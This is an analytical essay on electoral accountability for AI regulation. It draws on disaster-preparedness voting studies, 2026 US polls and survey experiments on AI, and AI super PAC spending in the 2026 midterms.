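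Bechtel and Mannino also studied what makes people want more disaster preparedness. Having lived through a disaster did not increase support, whether measured by people's own accounts or by records of damage and injuries where they lived, but information about costs and savings did. People who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more than people who didn't, who gave $44 million on average. In a second experiment, support for a dam that would save $20 million was nearly 5 points higher on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly in both experiments.

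These effects are modest and concern budgets instead of votes, but they cast doubt on the common expectation that people will demand AI regulation once AI has harmed them personally. A person who loses savings to an AI-assisted fraud learns that the danger is real, but not whether any particular law would have prevented the fraud. Katrina may have changed minds in California because it gave the whole country, including people who had never seen a flood, an example of failed defences.

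If voters do want prevention, politicians may be misreading them. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. After seeing their state's figures, people on average wanted about six times the current spending on each. Legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief, and they believed their constituents cared more about relief.

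This belief could sustain itself, because a legislator who expects no credit for preparedness has no reason to publicise it, and voters can't reward what they never hear about. A politician could break this cycle by campaigning on prevention, and there is tentative evidence from one federal programme that this works. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

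### How long voters remember

Politicians gain little from even a well-publicised precaution if voters forget it before the election. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller measured how long German voters rewarded a government for flood relief. In August 2002 the Elbe flooded parts of eastern Germany, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government responded with a large aid programme, weeks before a national election. The response raised the vote share of Schröder's Social Democrats in the flooded areas by about 7 percentage points. About a quarter of that gain remained at the next election in 2005, and none remained by 2009.

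A quarter of the reward remained after three years, so voters had not entirely forgotten the aid. But conditions were unusually favorable, because the aid was large and easy to trace to the government, and voters were rewarding relief rather than precaution. No comparable study tracks the reward for a precaution over time, and the American results suggest that voters may give little reward for one in the first place.

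Economic growth in the election year affects US presidential elections far more than growth earlier in the term. *Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) reports surveys and experiments in which people wanted to judge a president on the whole term, although many political scientists had concluded from the election-year effect that voters care only about the recent past. People had no easy way to add up four years of growth, so they used the last year instead. When Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz gave them the total in a simple form, they relied on the final year much less.

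Disaster relief does not follow this pattern. Healy and Malhotra found that relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, possibly because a relief payment is a single event that people can recall without adding anything up. People would probably remember an AI disaster as a single event too, but judge a slow loss of jobs as they judge the economy. If so, voters could still punish a president for a disaster early in the term, but would judge the job losses mostly by conditions in the final year.

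Healy and Lenz's result also suggests that a campaign group could help voters by publishing each legislator's full record on AI, which voters cannot easily compile themselves. Where the law allows a recall, as in the 2026 case in Piqua, Ohio, voters can also act before their attention fades.

Public interest in preventing disasters can fade quickly, even among the people with the strongest reason to care. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters ranked flood protection first. The two questions differed, so the fall was probably less steep than it looks. Still, if a legislature took three years to respond to an AI accident, much of the public pressure might be gone by then.

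### Whether voters blame the right people

Remembering a disaster does not help if voters punish someone who had nothing to do with it. Achen and Bartels (2004) argue in *Blind Retrospection* that voters regularly do this, punishing governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks, as long as people can find some way to blame the government for the event or the response to it.

In a famous example, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced his vote share by about 3 percentage points in the state's beach counties. Bunk, a website on American history, quotes their larger estimate of about ten points for the beach communities themselves. If voters will punish a president for shark attacks, they seem unlikely to reliably distinguish careless politicians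 from unlucky ones.

In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2017), a draft of the paper they published in 2018, Fowler and Hall tested the claim on all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack cost the president's party half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect too small to tell apart from zero. They tried ten versions of the analysis, some counting only election-year attacks or only presidents seeking re-election. Six versions showed a loss and four showed a gain, and only one of the ten results was statistically significant.

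Fowler and Hall then re-examined the New Jersey result. They reproduced the 3-point estimate almost exactly, but found that its size and certainty depended on choices made in the analysis. Including Essex County, which Achen and Bartels had left out because they considered it unlike the rest of the state, hardly changed the estimate but made it less certain, and other reasonable choices shrank it. The larger effect in the beach towns of Ocean County also shrank once they corrected for changes in town boundaries, and they found no such effect in the other beach counties.

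Their most damaging test applied the same kind of comparison between coastal and inland counties to nearly 600 state elections without a shark attack. In 32 per cent of these elections the estimated effect was at least as large as New Jersey's, and in 27 per cent it was statistically significant. A sound method should find a significant effect in about 5 per cent. Voting in coastal and inland counties often diverges for reasons unrelated to sharks, and that may be all that happened in New Jersey in 1916.

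Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general influence presidential elections, so the 97 attacks were irrelevant to their argument. They regarded 1916 as special because the attacks came in a cluster, hurt the local economy and followed a summer that Wilson had spent in the area. Fowler and Hall had already argued that if the case depends on such a rare combination, it provides little evidence about voters in general.

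Researchers have still not settled the matter. *Beaches or Boarding?* (February 2026) reexamines the 1916 election and notes that recent studies of irrelevant events reach contrasting conclusions. Researchers also disagree about whether college football results move votes, and *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* argues that they probably don't. On the sharks, Fowler and Hall have the stronger case. Their test on elections without attacks undermines both the narrow claim about New Jersey and the broad one, and the reply about the 97 attacks does not answer it. Whether voters misplace blame for larger events such as droughts remains open. If an incumbent lost votes after a disaster, that would not prove voters irrational, because, as *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues, a disaster can teach them something about the incumbent.

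Voters who punish officials for harm regardless of fault would also damage AI policy less than the debate implies. The governor in the earlier example values the office at 100 and faces a 10 per cent chance of serious harm without a precaution and a 2 per cent chance with it. If voters see every harm and punish the governor for it regardless of fault, the precaution cuts the governor's expected loss from 10 to 2. If they punish only a governor who skipped the precaution, it cuts the loss from 10 to 0. Voters who ignore fault therefore still provide most of the incentive, because officials lose no votes over a harm that never happens. The incentive fails when voters blame someone who has no power over the risk. A president could lose an election over an AI disaster while the members of Congress who blocked a bill to prevent it kept their seats.

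### What carries over to AI

The gap between what voters want and what they reward is probably the finding that applies best to AI. It arises because voters don't see the disasters that prevention averts and because a general election covers many issues. Both reasons apply at least as much to AI as to floods. A poll that finds large majorities for AI safety rules is therefore weak evidence that a politician would gain votes by passing them.

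Politicians may also favour prevention that voters can see. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government spent heavily on airport security, which was visible to every passenger. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security may even have received too much attention. An AI accident could similarly lead politicians to favour visible measures, such as banning the product involved, over less visible ones, such as inspecting how companies use unreleased models.

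The economics of prevention carry over less well to AI. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because disasters strike many counties every year and cause measurable losses. Researchers may eventually be able to do the same for frequent AI harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, by comparing places or industries with better and worse protection. The gravest harms feared from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful system, have no such record. Nobody can calculate a counterpart to the $15 for them, and a politician who wants to persuade voters has no equivalent of Katrina's $100 billion and $7 billion. This is a serious handicap because Anderson and her colleagues found that information about past losses can raise support for preparedness even without predictions of future ones.

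AI rules also face a different kind of opposition. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of a levee, whereas the cost of a testing requirement falls first on developers. That could make the requirement more popular, but developers are few, rich and well organised, and they can tell voters that the rule will lead to job losses. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Short's view that a backlash against prevention is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has bipartisan support, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. A well-funded campaign against an AI law would attack it on all three points.

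Voters may also assign blame differently after an AI disaster than after a natural one. No company causes a hurricane, so angry voters have mainly the government to blame. After an AI disaster they could also blame the developer, and politicians would have a strong incentive to encourage that. Voters might then demand that the company be punished but reelect the legislators who failed to regulate it.

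Finally, comparing relief with preparedness assumes that relief is possible. A government that neglects its levees can still compensate flooded households, and voters who reward it for that make an expensive mistake that they can survive and correct. If AI caused harm that money could not repair, politicians who had waited to earn credit for the response would have nothing useful to offer.

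## Polls and survey experiments on AI as a voting issue

A politician deciding whether to act on AI needs to know what voters want done and how many would change their vote over it. In the disaster studies, people told researchers that they preferred prevention but did not reward it in elections. American polls from 2026 suggest a similar gap on AI. Large majorities want the government to regulate developers, but very few people name AI as their top issue. The number of voters it would sway is hard to estimate, because polls taken within a few weeks of each other put the share moved by AI or data centres anywhere from under 0.5 per cent to 56 per cent.

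### What voters say they want

Pollsters with different methods and interests got similar answers about regulation. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports the best sample of the group, which a Democratic and a Republican polling firm drew at random from a national voter file. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey by the polling firm Change Research whose question included the main objection to regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) comes from an advocacy group and uses online panels that people choose to join. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll for Politico that asked about extinction.

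| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in Balara | 1,002 registered voters, May | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | Public 80%, innovation 19% |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China? | A majority said yes |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
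| Politico, in Hashim and colleagues | Americans, September | How great is the risk that AI "will destroy humanity"? | At least moderate: 63% |

The Fox News result matters most here because it rules out the explanation that an advocacy group found a majority by asking the wrong people. Wording still explains much of the size of these majorities. Hardly anyone opposes "protecting the public", and the no-regulation option in the AI Policy Institute's poll was unattractive because it also placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Required review of new models won by a smaller margin, 65 to 22, when the alternative was voluntary review, which is closer to what opponents of regulation propose. When respondents were asked simply whether they supported or opposed federal national-security testing, 59 per cent supported it.

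The institute found that 86 per cent want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to inflate support because some respondents agree with whatever they read, and it mentioned no drawbacks to the switch. The forced-choice questions are better evidence, and they show that the public wants rules but not prohibition. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory standards to the same ban by 66 to 21. A legislator who saw only the first of these two results would greatly overestimate demand for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

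Voters are less clear about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 51 per cent said the federal government had a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, and 54 per cent said the same of the technology industry. Respondents could choose both in that poll, but when the AI Policy Institute made people pick one, 62 per cent preferred government-led standards and 24 per cent preferred company-led ones.

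The Politico question measures alarm but poorly predicts what people will do about it. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17 per cent said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Yet AI was not near the top of their concerns in the election seven weeks later, as it surely would have been if they had held that belief the way they hold beliefs about their rent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results, noted that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

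Democrats and Republicans differ little on most of these questions. In the Fox News poll, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans favoured putting the public first, and the parties were two to six points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions. This agreement makes a law easier to pass, but it gives voters less to choose between. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which people also had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Voters who want stricter rules but trust neither party to write them have no obvious way to vote for those rules.

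### Why the salience figures clash

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected the low estimates of AI's salience just before the November elections. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compared several higher ones just after. The figures differ mainly because the pollsters asked different questions.

| What the voter had to do | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name, unprompted, the issue most important to their vote | New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centres: under 0.5% |
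| Pick the most important problem facing the country | Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI: 3% |
| Pick the most important of 15 issues in their vote | TrueDot, October | Data centres: 3% |
| Say how much data centres mattered to their vote | AP Voter Poll, November | "Crucial": about 25% |
| Say how much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | NBC exit poll, November | "Crucial" 23%, "major factor" 33%, together 56% |

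The first three questions allow one answer each, so someone who ranks AI second out of twenty issues, behind the economy, counts the same as someone who has never thought about it. The last two let voters rate issues separately, and voters rate many of them highly. In the NBC exit poll, 90 per cent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 per cent the cost of living, 74 per cent the war in Iran and 73 per cent immigration enforcement. With the 56 per cent for AI and data centres, these figures add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major, which is more than a single vote can depend on heavily.

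Some of the apparent disagreement between the polls comes from comparing the wrong figures. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) gives the AP Voter Poll's sample as about 80,000 voters. The poll's 25 per cent is close to the matching figure, the 23 per cent who answered "crucial" to NBC, and seems to contradict the exit poll only when compared with the 56 per cent.

TrueDot's survey of 1,952 registered voters included an experiment on question wording. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. In that half, 33 per cent of everyone asked said that data centres had influenced them. The gap was 24 points, and chance alone would rarely produce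 a gap of more than about 4 points between two groups of this size. Asking "how much" implies that there was some influence, and many people go along with that out of politeness. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but random assignment makes the comparison believable regardless of who paid.

Open-ended questions probably understate AI's importance to voters. A voter who is angry about an electricity bill and blames a data centre for it will most likely answer "the cost of living", which the pollster will file under the economy. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues on these grounds that data centres mattered more than was suggested by the 3 per cent who named them in an NBC poll in October. That is plausible, though the same argument could inflate the importance of almost any issue that affects prices.

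The filtered question, at 33 per cent, is therefore the best available estimate of how many voters gave data centres any real weight, and the single-choice questions are the best guide to how many gave them the most. Neither is an estimate of *s* in the earlier inequality, which is how far voters act on what they see. A voter can care a great deal about an issue without changing their vote because of it. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

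### Data centres, bills, jobs and the models themselves

Even the 56 per cent may not reflect concern about the models that frontier developers build. Lundry describes the exit-poll question as covering "AI and data centers", whereas CBS News and Reason both write "AI data centers". If the question covered both subjects, voters worried about noise from a data centre would have given the same answer as voters worried about an engineered pandemic, and the first group was probably far larger. If it covered only data centres, the 56 per cent does not measure concern about the models at all.

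Opposition to data centres depends strongly on distance. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in their state and 65 per cent in their own town. Views of AI do not change with distance in this way, and some people appear to hold opposite views of AI models and data centres. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that nearly 55 per cent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, while 27 per cent preferred a pause. Only 29 per cent of the same group would support a data centre within ten miles of home. Data centres also face opposition at the national level. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), 52 per cent of 3,915 likely voters surveyed in the last week of October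 said that new data centres were bad for the country, and 26 per cent said that they were good.

When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills, 15 per cent harms from AI, 15 per cent strain on the grid and 13 per cent water use. A University of Houston poll found that 76 per cent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. A legislator could address that worry by making data centres pay more for power, without regulating what companies train or how they test it.

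One poll suggests that voters partly connect data centres with AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57 per cent chose the ban. Support for the same ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules. Those rules would not have lowered electricity bills, so part of the opposition to data centres may be a protest against unregulated AI by people who have no better way to express it. However, the regulated option also promised job protections such as retraining, so the 19-point drop cannot all be attributed to the safety rules.

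Jobs are a third concern. About 80 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause mass unemployment, according to a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite. Far fewer worry about losing their own jobs soon. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found that 27 per cent of voters were fairly or very worried about losing their job to AI within two years, 47 per cent were not worried at all, and 2 per cent said that it had already happened. In the same survey, 76 per cent wanted to require employers to report layoffs caused by AI, though this measure would take effect only after companies had built and deployed the systems.

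The salience of controlling frontier models before they cause harm is lower than most of the headline figures for AI, and no poll here measures it separately. Politicians can respond to what voters care about most by relocating a data center, capping electricity bills or paying for retraining, without controlling frontier models.

### An experiment in seven countries

In ordinary polls, people judge one policy at a time, so they can easily favour everything. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher shows them two packages of randomly chosen features at a time and has them choose the one they prefer. Over thousands of choices, each feature appears alongside every combination of the others, so the researcher can isolate how much that feature changes a package's chance of being chosen.

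Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experiment used proposals for regulating AI that varied in three ways: whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or promote technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks in that area. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. Lundgren and Tallberg registered their main hypotheses in advance, which limits their ability to select favourable results afterwards.

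The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. A negative number means respondents preferred the opposite feature, and an asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero by the usual standard.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
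| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. Its effect was similar in all three areas, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. The effect was larger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, and did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right.

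An effect of 12.5 points means that respondents chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in three sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. If those pairs are excluded arithmetically, respondents chose safety over innovation about 61 per cent of the time, and about 65 per cent in the United States. That is a clear majority, though well short of the 80 to 19 in the Fox News poll. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that support for safety falls somewhat when people have to weigh it alongside other things.

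Many of the choices were also fairly casual. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56 per cent of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen had roughly half as much effect as its purpose. In the United States, 43.5 per cent failed a demanding question designed to check whether they were reading carefully. Neither problem biases the result, since the order was random and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. But they do not suggest that most people feel strongly about AI regulation.

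People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs cared 8.5 points less about safety and 8.6 points more about government authority than people with none of these. Legislators resemble the first group more than the average voter does.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, is the approach furthest from what citizens want, including American citizens. The experiment supports this within limits. It did not mention frontier models, and no proposal came with a drawback such as higher taxes or a slower economy. Most importantly, respondents chose between policies, not politicians, so a government could be as far from what citizens want as the experiment implies without losing votes.

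### Experiments that vary the candidate

Toscano and Stone asked more directly about votes. In January 2026, they surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, in a national sample and in six states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah). Each respondent read about one congressional candidate in their district. The survey randomly assigned the candidate a party, Democrat or Republican, and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

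Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, particularly among their own party's voters. The other two positions reduced support for candidates in the six states. Republican voters nationally were roughly neutral on them, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed candidates who supported preemption (a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter). The institute had campaigned against preemption before it ran the survey, but its questions were more neutral than that history might suggest, and some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI.

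Toscano and Stone say plainly that a politician's stance on AI affects voters' choices, but their design does not support so firm an answer. Random assignment shows which positions are more popular, which they rightly call a causal estimate, but it does not show how many votes would move. They themselves advise caution about people's reports of vote-shifting. The imaginary candidate had no opponent and no position on prices or immigration. A Trump voter in Louisiana who says that preemption makes a Republican less appealing would have to vote for a Democrat or stay at home in November to act on that view. The same answer would be a more serious threat to the candidate in a primary, because the voter could choose another Republican.

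The liability question also concerned children, who tend to draw more sympathy than other victims. Voters in the survey also supported penalties for more distant dangers, and 69 per cent wanted major fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. But that question presented the fines as a policy, without linking them to a candidate.

A stronger test would combine the trade-offs in Lundgren and Tallberg's study with the candidates in Toscano and Stone's. It would present people with pairs of candidates who differed at random in party, in their plans for prices and immigration, and in their position on testing frontier models. People's choices would show how often voters give up something else they want, including their own party, to get a stricter AI policy. Politicians worried about losing votes need this information when deciding whether to support such a policy.

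### Quiet politics and intense voters

If few votes depend on AI, the companies avoid punishment and also gain influence over the rules. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained how this happens in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. Voters paid no attention to takeovers, so politicians had no reason to become experts in them and deferred to the people who were. Managers could lobby with knowledge that nobody else had, sit on the groups that drafted the rules and shape how journalists described the issue. They fared worse on executive pay, which made voters angry, because politicians defer less to expertise when they are afraid of the public.

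Frontier model testing looks like a quiet issue in Culpepper's sense, because it is technical and much of the expertise is inside the companies. Low salience may weaken the content of laws more than it stops them from passing. With 78 per cent of voters in favour of mandatory standards, a legislator has good reason to pass a law that can be called a standard. But hardly any of those voters will find out which models it covers, who checks the tests or what happens to a company that fails them, the details companies care about most.

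Data centres now attract more public attention than the rules on AI models, and politicians can respond to public concern about data centres while leaving the rules on models to be negotiated with little scrutiny. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Hashim and colleagues report that by September 2026 the leaders of the major AI companies were calling for federal legislation and a slower pace of development. Culpepper's argument still applies when an industry asks for rules, because the industry has a large say in which rules it gets when the public isn't paying attention.

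The main reply is that a small group of voters can decide an election. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political groups that support AI safety, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters", even if they are a small part of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet people who vote solely on one of them can swing an election.

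To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose that 300,000 people vote in a congressional race and 3 per cent of them, or 9,000, care about AI above all. Four fifths of these want strict rules and the rest oppose them. In each camp, one voter in five would otherwise have backed the other candidate and switches because of AI. The candidate who favours strict rules gains 1,440 voters and loses 360, a net gain of 1,080. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2,160 votes, or 0.7 percentage points. That would decide a few very close races. If only 0.5 per cent of voters care most about AI, the margin moves by about 0.1 points and decides almost none. The reply therefore depends heavily on which of the salience figures is right, and on whether the voters counted in them care about AI models at all. Some may mainly oppose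 a nearby data centre and be satisfied with a candidate who moves it to another county.

The comparison with guns also suggests how a minority could block AI regulation. Opponents of gun control are the standard American example of an intense minority, and they have often prevailed over a larger but less committed majority. People who work for AI companies or invest in them have more at stake in a testing law than nearly anyone who would benefit from it, and they too can vote on that issue alone, as well as donate money. Whichever side cares more has an advantage, and the polls on what voters want do not measure how much each side cares.

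Voters who care strongly about an issue help their cause most when few other people vote, as in a primary, and when the candidates clearly disagree on the issue. Politicians also need to know that these voters exist before they can fear them. Supporters of AI regulation have the advantage that their numbers seem to be growing. Hardly anyone would have named AI as a top issue in 2024, but 74 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected it to become more important politically. If the share in the example rose from 3 to 9 per cent and nothing else changed, the margin would move by about 2.2 points, which politicians in competitive seats would find hard to ignore.

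## The 2026 United States elections as a test

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. These were the first national elections in which groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily, and residents of dozens of towns also voted directly on data centres. They are the obvious test of whether voters reward or punish politicians over AI.

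A candidate's defeat is evidence of accountability over AI only if the candidates differed on AI, voters knew it, and the difference changed enough votes to decide the result. Few of the 2026 contests clearly meet these conditions, and those that come closest were about the construction of data centers.

### Two networks and $79 million

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats (*A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, 2026).

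That total combines two camps with opposed aims. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. The priorities of its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, include keeping the states' authority over AI, protecting whistleblowers, and making companies tell lawmakers ahead of time what they are doing with advanced AI (Texas Tribune, 2026).

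In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The stipulation probably matters less than it seems, because a nonprofit can spend one donor's money on lobbying and another's on campaigns. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one quarter (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). People with a stake in a leading AI developer therefore helped pay for both sides, so a win for the safety side was not simply a win for the public over the industry.

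White counts $50.2 million of the spending as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. The Democratic total does not show that AI groups wanted a Democratic Congress, because it includes money spent for or against individual Democrats in primaries. A single New York primary accounts for about two fifths of it. Sledge found that the two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and by late October only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

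Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups kept away from close races because they had realised how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have had a reason to prefer safe seats anyway. Backing a certain winner does not change who holds the seat, but it may earn a group the goodwill of someone who will vote on AI laws, and it lets the group advertise a high success rate. Safe seats raised the success rate of Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Its success rate was 91 per cent overall, but 56 per cent in the competitive races, where its money could have affected the result.

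Leading the Future had a similarly impressive record in the primaries. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that 25 of its 28 candidates had won, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. This record is not evidence that voters liked the group's position on AI. If the spending bought influence, it did so through legislators' gratitude and did not need to change any voter's choice.

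### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight over AI took place in June, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

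Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Lasher, like the legislator he beat, had campaigned on AI safety, and that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. A voter who wanted strict rules could have chosen either man, so the result cannot show whether voters wanted such rules. Leading the Future's $8.1 million appeared to punish a legislator for regulating the industry, but it did not keep a supporter of strict rules from winning the nomination.

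Leading the Future may instead have aimed to deter legislators in other states from writing AI laws. Its spending could do that, whoever holds the seat, by convincing them that they would face millions of dollars in opposition. The deterrent depends on their believing that the money caused Bores's defeat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who took the group's silence about his loss as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. The silence is weak evidence, since the group might also have kept quiet because its involvement was unpopular.

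The race is also awkward for the safety side, because Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one and lost. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers wanted to be able to say they had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Nobody can tell whether Bores would have done worse without their support.

Voters may have had the most influence before voting began. Two leading candidates in a Democratic primary ran on AI safety, perhaps because they expected their voters to want it. Under Manin's theory, this would be a form of control, but the election result would not show it because the candidates agreed on this issue and voters could not choose between them on it.

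### South Carolina and the national swing

The Senate race in South Carolina looks more like a real choice. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, by Stan's count. White's figure, from the morning after the election, was nearly $4.1 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her opponent "Data Center Darline", won. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes this as the only competitive general-election race that Leading the Future entered.

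Andrews won in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere they had a chance. They took control of Congress and won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, which had long seemed out of reach. The morning after the vote, Hashim reported that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and very few voters had told pollsters before the vote that AI was their most important issue.

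The race-by-race results in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) allow a rough check on whether AI money made a difference. The table lists the competitive races with AI spending that had a result by the next morning.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for the Republican | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican | Lost |
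| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for the Republican, in his primary | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against the Republican, and $977,000 from another safety group for the Democrat, in his primary | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for the Republican, in her primary, and $612,000 from a safety group against her | Lost |
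| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for the Republican, in his primary | Won |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for the Republican | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | Lost |

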